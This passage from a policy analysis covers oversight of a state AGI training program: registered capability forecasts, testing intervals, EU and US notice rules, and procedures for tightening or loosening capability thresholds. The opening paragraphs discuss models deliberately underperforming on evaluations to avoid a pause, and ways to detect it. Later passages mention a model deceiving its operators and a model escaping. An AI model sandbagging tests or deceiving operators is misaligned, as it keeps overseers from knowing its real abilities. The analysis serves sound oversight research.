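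A registered forecast also helps testers notice when a score is suspiciously low. If the project predicted a score between 25 and 48 and the model scored 12, the testers should investigate before accepting the result. They could train the model further on similar tasks, since a model that is hiding an ability may improve implausibly fast. They could also examine the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the mechanism behind an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows in a model's behavior, so internal checks may detect it earlier than tests can.

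The forecast gives no protection if the smaller models were underperforming too, because the forecasters would then expect a low score. A model that held back only slightly could also stay within the forecast range. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats deception during evaluations as a danger that affects every other category of risk, and recommends thresholds with a margin of safety. A model would have to hide more of its ability to avoid a pause if the limit were 42 instead of 50, but no margin is large enough if the model can choose its own score.

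### Reporting levels and tests during training

If forecasts are unreliable, the project needs to test often enough to notice when one is going wrong. The reporting level of 30 gives warning only if the model scores between 30 and 50 on at least one test, so the project needs to test more often when the model is improving quickly.

Suppose a model scores 28 and gains 10 points each time its effective compute doubles. The table compares three intervals that Hastings-Woodhouse found in the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in that order.

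| Test after effective compute grows by | Successive scores | Warning before 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 28, 38, 48, 58 | Two reports |
| A factor of 4 | 28, 48, 68 | One report |
| A factor of 6 | 28, 54 | None |

In general, the largest safe factor is 2^(b/g), where b is the gap between the reporting level and the threshold, and g is the number of points the model gains per doubling. Here it is 2^(20/10), or 4. If the model gained 20 points per doubling, the project would have to test at every doubling or lower the reporting level. Nobody knows g in advance, so the project should start with short intervals and lengthen them only after several accurate forecasts.

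Compute intervals also leave a long gap near the end of a run. If a cluster works at a steady rate, the last doubling of compute takes half the run. In the earlier example of a 29-day run, a rule that requires a test at every doubling would allow more than 14 days between the last test during training and the one at the end. The whole run could fall between two quarterly reports. A weekly test would fill the gap, and the project could use a short automated version to keep the cost down. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a report whenever a model shows any ability on an agreed list, even if no test is due.

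Each of these tests could have its own registered forecast. The board would then learn within weeks how accurate the forecasters were, while there was still time to stop the run. If the model scored 38 at the halfway point when they had predicted 27, the board could demand a new forecast before it allowed the second half of the run.

### Existing duties to give notice before training

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules, but they mostly concern the size of a model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. Companies can know this early because they allocate computing capacity before training, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The company may argue in its notice that the model is not dangerous enough for the extra duties, but the Commission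 can reject that argument. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to fine companies that break the rules, according to its *General FAQ*.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to pre-registration. CSET describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must define levels of risk and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far, give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain its assumptions. It must decide when to run lighter tests, for example after a set amount of time or training compute. It must give every revision a date, a version number and an explanation, and provide the EU's AI Office with an unredacted copy within five business days.

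AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the Code's requirement that companies decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable. But the deadline for confirming the framework depends on when the company notifies the Commission and when the model goes on sale, so the company may not have to finish the framework before training begins. The company predicts when it will reach a level of risk, but it does not have to predict what a particular model will score or give anyone a sealed test.

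American rules and proposals require less. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to tell the government about plans to train very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it never required specific tests or reports of particular abilities. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company as soon as it had "initiated the training of" a large enough model, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan. But the company's report on that model would be due only by the time of deployment, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make government testing mandatory after training and before release. The 2026 order on advanced AI also concerns models close to release.

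| Rule or proposal | When the developer must act | Forecast of abilities | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of knowing a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | No | In force |
| EU code of practice | At least two weeks before sale | Date of reaching the next level of risk | Voluntary |
| 2023 US order | When planning to train above 10²⁶ operations | No | Revoked |
| FRONTIER Act | By deployment | No | Not passed |
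| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Before release | No | Not passed |

None of these would clearly bind a government AGI program. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, 2026), and the American rules and bills are aimed at companies.

A proposal for regulating companies offers a better model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to notify the government of planned training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, with evidence of the abilities they expected and their plans for testing and security. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

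Congress could apply the final stage of that proposal to a state project from the beginning, since the government would be planning the runs anyway. It could bar the project from spending money on a large run until the holder confirmed that all six entries were under seal. The holder would only need to check that the record was complete, not judge whether the forecast was right or the threshold wise.

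## Rules for changing a threshold during the program

A threshold that nobody can change will sometimes be wrong. The testers may have misjudged how hard their tasks are, or the model may be dangerous in a way they never tested. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a threshold can cover too much and too little at once, for instance if a harmless model completed 50 of the 100 research tasks while a model that was good at deceiving its operators completed only 20. But a threshold won't restrain the project's leaders if they can change it whenever it gets in their way.

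### The parts of a revision rule

Congress or the board could settle most of the procedure before training starts, while nobody knows which model it will affect.

Anyone who works on the model should be able to propose a stricter threshold, because the person who notices a danger may be junior. A request to loosen a threshold should come from the director in writing, so that later investigators know who wanted it. The rule should also limit repeated requests. If the board has a 20 percent chance of granting each unjustified request, a director who makes five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Congress could require new evidence before the director asks again.

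Arnold and Bernardo want the law to specify the data, criteria and public input that officials must consider. In a secret project, scientists with clearances would have to stand in for the public. Before loosening a threshold, the director should have to show that the higher level is safe or that the test measures the wrong thing. The drawbacks of a pause and a rival's progress are reasons to take a risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. If the president wants to accept the risk anyway, it is more honest to grant a waiver for one model than to change the threshold, because the old limit still applies to the next model.

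The rule also has to cover changes in measurement that keep the number the same. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, show how much depends on what developers count. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of another of its models, R1, but the widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 left out the computation that went into R1. An AGI project could similarly keep its threshold at 50 tasks but cut the number of attempts allowed from ten to one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sensibly recommend being able to replace the metric as well as the number, but a new metric should have to go through the same procedure as a new number.

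The people who ask to loosen a threshold should not decide whether to grant the request. On a five-member board, loosening a threshold could require four votes, the same majority needed to approve a model at a checkpoint. The change could then take effect 30 days after the board notifies Congress, which would leave time for objections.

A looser threshold should normally apply only to the next model. If builders expect that they can raise the threshold during a training run, they have less reason to plan for a pause. A stricter threshold should apply at once, including to a model already in training, because the danger is the same whenever the testers discover it.

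The board should report every change to the congressional committees and to whoever holds the sealed record, and it should publish the direction and size of the change.

If nobody reaches a decision, the old threshold should stay in force. This matters most when a board loses its quorum, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did. Putting an expiry date on a threshold forces officials to reconsider it, but if they miss the date, the project may have no limit at all. Congress could prevent that by making the authority to train expire along with the threshold.

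### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, and took 20 months to let it fly again. A rule for revising thresholds could likewise make it faster to tighten a threshold than to loosen one.

| | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose it | Any tester, engineer or board member | The director, in writing |
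| Evidence | A credible sign of danger | Proof that the higher level is safe or the test is faulty |
| Decision | One official at once, then a majority of the board within 30 days | Four of five board members |
| Wait | None | 30 days after notice to Congress |
| Model already in training | Covered | Not covered, unless the test was faulty |
| If nobody decides | The stricter limit stays | The old limit stays |

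The main argument for making thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten is that wrongly loosening one can do more damage. If the board tightens a threshold by mistake, the project loses some weeks and the board can restore the old limit. If it loosens one by mistake, a model may escape or a spy may steal it, and the board cannot undo either by voting again. The board also faces more pressure to loosen thresholds than to tighten them, because few people in the project would advance their careers by asking for a tighter one.

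False alarms are a serious objection. Suppose a weekly test wrongly signals danger 2 percent of the time, or about once in a year of training. If each false alarm tightened the threshold enough to stop work, and undoing the change took six months, the project would spend a third of its time paused for no reason. After such pauses, board members might hesitate to impose a stricter limit because it would take so long to remove, and the quick procedure would then make the project less safe.

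The rule can avoid much of this by making it easier to reverse a false alarm than to loosen the registered threshold. Suppose an official cuts the limit from 50 to 40 after an alarming result, and a second test shows the result was wrong. A simple majority of the board should be able to restore the limit to 50, because the project had already registered that threshold. Raising it above 50 should require the slow procedure. If the board corrected each false alarm within 30 days, the project would spend about 8 percent of its time under a mistakenly lowered limit, instead of a third.

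Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Each 30-day wait would use up about a sixth of that lead, so a project that needed several revisions a year could lose all of it. A rival could also exploit the rule by leaking some of the hidden tasks. The testers would then have to distrust the scores and might pause the project.

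This is a good argument for a short wait and a narrow emergency waiver, but a weaker one for making thresholds easy to raise, because the president could use it for every model as long as the race lasted. A waiver could cover one model for 30 days, require the president's signature and go to the congressional committees within 48 hours. Congress could also limit the number of waivers per year to keep them from becoming routine.

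### Four procedures already in use

None of these procedures governs a state AGI project, but each one addresses a different part of the problem.

#### The European Commission's power over the compute threshold

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law.

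The Commission must first consult experts from each member state. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, either body can block the change within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97* adds that either can revoke it at any time.

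The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026, and there is no public sign that the Commission has changed it since. One reason may be that people who agree the threshold is outdated want different changes. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own companies some work. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wanted a revision along with a way for companies to contest how the law classified their models.

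In February 2026, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. An expert panel that advises on enforcement started work in June. At its November meeting, the panel discussed evaluations, weapons, cyber risk and loss of control, but the European Commission's account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, lists no work on the compute threshold.

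The Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the ordinary legislative procedure in May 2026, before the Commission had used its faster power to make revisions. The amendment mainly addressed problems in carrying out the Act, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A power to revise quickly does not help unless someone has to use it by a set date. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold as well as continuous assessment by regulators and experts. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds and counting rules every three or six months.

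The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a single model below 10²⁵ operations if it decides that the model matches models above that threshold in capability or impact. The expert panel can prompt it to do so. This power would suit a state project better, because an AGI board with a similar power could stop one worrying model at 35 tasks without first agreeing on a new threshold for every model.

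#### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of companies and academics, and whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply.

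The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. This makes it hard for an agency to loosen the law quietly, but tightening it is just as slow. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, so the procedure has no real track record yet. For a federal project, a yearly report would at least prompt Congress to review the threshold regularly, but it would not be enough by itself, because a project could complete several training runs in a year.

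#### Five-year reviews under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants at least every five years. Seven outside scientists advise the agency, including at least one physician and one member of the National Academy of Sciences. If the EPA departs from their advice on an important point, it has to explain why. In 2001, the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits to protect health.

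The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. It left its 1978 limit on lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent after an environmental group won a court order for a review. The same year, it set the limit on ozone at 75 parts per billion, although its scientific advisers had unanimously recommended 60 to 70. President Obama stopped the agency from tightening that limit in 2011, and the limit did not fall to 70 until 2015.

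The scientific committee has not been secure either, because the head of the EPA appoints its members. The Biden administration dismissed all of them in 2021, and the Trump administration did the same in January 2025. The agency tightened its limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024. In November 2025, under new leadership, it asked a court to strike down the new limit.

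Still, the reviews have produced several stricter limits that the EPA might never have adopted on its own. The reviews worked largely because outsiders could read the evidence and sue when the agency was late. Outsiders could do neither with a secret AGI project, so a missed review would need an automatic consequence, such as a bar on starting the next large training run.

The Clean Air Act also requires that, if the EPA loosens a limit, areas that had not met the old one keep pollution controls at least as strict as before. An AGI project could similarly keep the security measures it had planned for a score of 50 even after the board raised the threshold to 60. The higher threshold would then give the director more time to train but would not let the director save money on guards and locked-down computers.

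#### Trial plans that the FDA has agreed to

Before a company starts a major drug trial, it can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to agree to the trial's design and size in a special protocol assessment. The agency aims to answer within 45 days. Once testing begins, the law allows changes to the agreement only if the company and the agency agree in writing, or if a senior FDA official finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has come up since the trial began. The official must document the issue and offer the company a meeting.

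In 2013, the FDA withdrew its agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial plan for Vascepa, a fish-oil drug. The trial had shown that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as the plan required. But trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks, so the agency decided that the result could no longer support wider use of Vascepa. Amarin appealed and lost.

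The FDA based its decision on evidence from outside the trial, which is the right kind for a change in the middle of a test. But the decision may have delayed a useful treatment. A later trial with more than 8,000 patients found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a quarter, and the agency approved that use in 2019. Some scientists suspect the placebo made the drug look better than it was.

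The FDA procedure mainly protects a company from a regulator that changes its mind. An AGI project would need protection from its own builders changing their minds, but the same test could work. To loosen a threshold during training, a director would have to identify a scientific problem that was discovered after the run began and did not depend on the model's own score.

### Why Congress cannot veto a single revision

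It would be unconstitutional for Congress to let the board revise thresholds but keep the right to reject any change it dislikes. The European Parliament has that right over the Commission.

Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to reverse the decision under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled the House's vote invalid. A vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so it has to pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. Nearly 200 laws contained similar provisions at the time. The same reasoning rules out a veto by a committee, or by both chambers without the president.

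If the board raised the threshold from 50 to 65, the House could not cancel the change on its own. Congress could pass a law to cancel it, but a president who wanted the higher threshold would veto that law, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

#### Notice and waiting periods

Congress can still require the executive branch to give notice and wait before changing a threshold, as it does for most large arms sales. The administration must notify Congress of those sales 30 days in advance, or 15 days for close allies. Members who object sometimes get a sale changed or delayed, but Congress has never blocked one by passing a resolution against it. In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the wait for about $8 billion in sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, and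 Trump vetoed them all.

A waiting period gives members of Congress time to ask questions and build opposition, but it cannot stop a determined president. The emergency exception is also a weak point, so for an AGI project Congress should define an emergency narrowly, for instance as an attack already under way, and should not accept a general statement that national security requires speed.

#### Joint resolutions

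A joint resolution is a form of law, so it satisfies *Chadha*. The main choice is whether Congress must pass one to stop a threshold change or to allow it.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new federal regulation by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. Congress did this only once before 2017. Most cancellations since then came soon after the White House changed parties, when a new president was glad to cancel a predecessor's rules. A president would rarely sign a resolution against a threshold that their own administration had just raised.

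Requiring Congress to approve a threshold change is a much stronger check than letting Congress block one, because the change fails if either chamber does nothing. Congress already uses both rules for agreements to share civilian nuclear technology. An agreement that meets all the legal conditions takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a law against it. If the president exempts an agreement from a condition, it takes effect only if Congress votes for it. The 2008 agreement with India needed such a vote because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

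Congress could set different rules for tightening and loosening AI thresholds. Tightening would take effect at once, and Congress could reverse it by an ordinary law. Loosening would take effect only after a joint resolution of approval, with a guaranteed vote in each chamber within 30 days. Technical corrections that loosen a threshold would therefore have to wait for politicians who may not understand them. Congress could reduce that problem by letting the board correct proven faults in a test without a vote, and requiring a vote only for changes to the level of ability at which work must stop.

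Secrecy would make a congressional vote on a threshold awkward, but Congress already passes yearly intelligence bills with a classified annex that members can read in a secure room. Members could vote publicly to move a threshold from 50 to 65 without revealing any of the tasks.

#### Reports to committees

The third tool is a duty to report in secret. The president must approve a covert operation in a written finding before it begins, and the finding cannot cover past actions. The president must then report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, to only eight leaders of Congress. A similar rule for AI thresholds would stop a director from raising a threshold after a model has crossed it and backdating the change.

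The congressional intelligence committees depend on the executive branch to tell them about secret programs. In 2009, CIA director Leon Panetta informed them of one that the agency had kept from Congress for almost eight years. The executive branch would find it harder to withhold test scores if the testers sent them directly to the committees.

Committees also have some informal power to refuse changes. When agencies want to move money between programs, they usually ask the committees that control their budgets, even though a committee's refusal has no legal force under *Chadha*. They accept refusals because the committees can cut their funds the next year. The Pentagon broke with this custom in March 2019, when it moved $1 billion toward a wall on the Mexican border over the objections of House committee leaders. An AGI project could likewise change a threshold over a committee's objections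 if the president cared more about the model than about next year's budget.

### A technical body with a political override

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lets a technical body change limits and lets governments overrule it. In member countries, the draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because capabilities are hard to forecast.

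The head of the technical body could change these limits immediately "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The old limit would return after 30 days unless an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved the change. Each member would have a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the rule that the council acts only by unanimous consensus.

This rule works well for two rivals who do not trust each other, since neither has to accept a lasting change it opposes. It would work less well inside one country. Under the treaty draft, if testers discovered a danger and the head of the technical body cut the limit in half, one government could restore the old limit by refusing to vote. The president could do the same in a state project, so a tighter threshold should stay until the board votes to remove it. The treaty draft also does not require an immediate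 change to make the limit stricter. A head of the technical body who feared falling behind a country outside the treaty might call that a security risk and raise the limit for 30 days, about as long as the training run in the example.

Two other provisions would carry over well to an AGI project. The technical body could pause a run if monitoring showed worrying abilities, without changing the general limit. Before the run began, it would also approve a set of small changes to the training procedure that the builders could make without asking again. The reserve tasks in the sealed record would likewise allow changes to the project's tests without a new request.

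### A request to raise the threshold from 50 to 65

Halfway through a 29-day run, the model completes 44 of the 100 research tasks. Its score has risen about 10 points with each doubling of training computation. At that rate, it will reach 50, the threshold at which training must stop, on about day 22. It would reach about 54 if the run continued to the end. The director asks to raise the threshold to 65 because the tasks have proved easier than expected.

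The tasks might really be too easy, as some may take a skilled researcher only a week or two instead of the intended month. But the model may also be better at AI research than the builders predicted, which is what the threshold is supposed to detect. A score of 44 is consistent with both explanations. The builders are not allowed to see the hidden tasks, so unless someone has leaked them, the director must be relying on the scores.

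A threshold of 65 keeps the original standard only if 30 of the 100 tasks are so easy that any good model completes them, which the testers can check. If e tasks are that easy, the threshold should be all the easy tasks plus half of the others, or e + (100 − e)/2. That simplifies to 50 + e/2, which equals 65 when e is 30.

To find e, the testers could give each task to a skilled researcher outside the project and count how many finish within two weeks. They would need to recruit 100 researchers with clearances before the run. A random sample of 40 tasks would need fewer researchers, but it would leave e uncertain by about 10 either way. In both cases, the results would arrive at about the time the run was due to end.

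Suppose the researchers find that 20 tasks are too easy. Then the director was partly right, and the equivalent threshold would be 60. When the model reached 50 on day 22, it had completed the 20 easy tasks and 30 of the other 80, so its success rate on real month-long tasks was about 38 percent.

#### If Congress set the threshold

The run stops on day 22, and the director has to persuade Congress. The next step depends on how Congress wrote the law. If the statute sets the threshold at half of a set of month-long research tasks, the testers can replace the 20 easy tasks without a vote, because those tasks never met the definition. The model's score then falls to about 38, and training can resume within weeks.

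If the statute fixes a score of 50 on the official test, Congress has to amend the statute to change the score. An ordinary bill could take many months, so the director would probably try to add the change to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Most members would not have seen the tasks and might accept the director's figure of 65 instead of the 60 that the evidence supports. The higher number would stay in the law after the testers replaced the easy tasks, so a later model could complete 64 percent of real month-long tasks without triggering a pause. Congress could avoid this by making the higher number expire when the testers adopt a new set of tasks.

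#### If an independent board set it

The board receives the request, keeps the threshold at 50 and orders the two-week check. The run stops on day 22 as planned. The results arrive a week later, and the board refuses to raise the threshold to 65 because a model at that level would complete 45 of the 80 harder tasks, or 56 percent. Four of the five members vote to replace the 20 easy tasks with reserve tasks that researchers have already checked.

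The threshold is still 50, but the change in effect loosens it, since a model that had to stop may now continue. The board therefore notifies Congress and waits 30 days. Training resumes on about day 60, after a pause of more than five weeks. That is about a fifth of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, which is a long delay for correcting a mistake in a test. Congress could reasonably allow a one-week wait when researchers who know nothing about the model's score have shown that the test is faulty. Training would then resume about two weeks after it stopped.

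#### If the project's leaders set it

The director approves the request the same day, and training continues to the end. The model finishes with a score of 54. It has completed 34 of the 80 harder tasks, or about 43 percent, so it never reached the level of ability the original threshold was meant to detect. The project loses no time, and the director seems to have judged the matter well.

But the director decided before anyone had checked the tasks. If eight or fewer had been too easy, a model scoring 54 would have reached the original standard, and training would have continued anyway. A sealed record would show that the director raised the limit a week before the model would have reached it. Without one, people outside the project would see only a successful run and a threshold of 65. That threshold would also apply to the next model, and since the director no longer needed the two-week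 check, the testers might never find out how many tasks were too easy.
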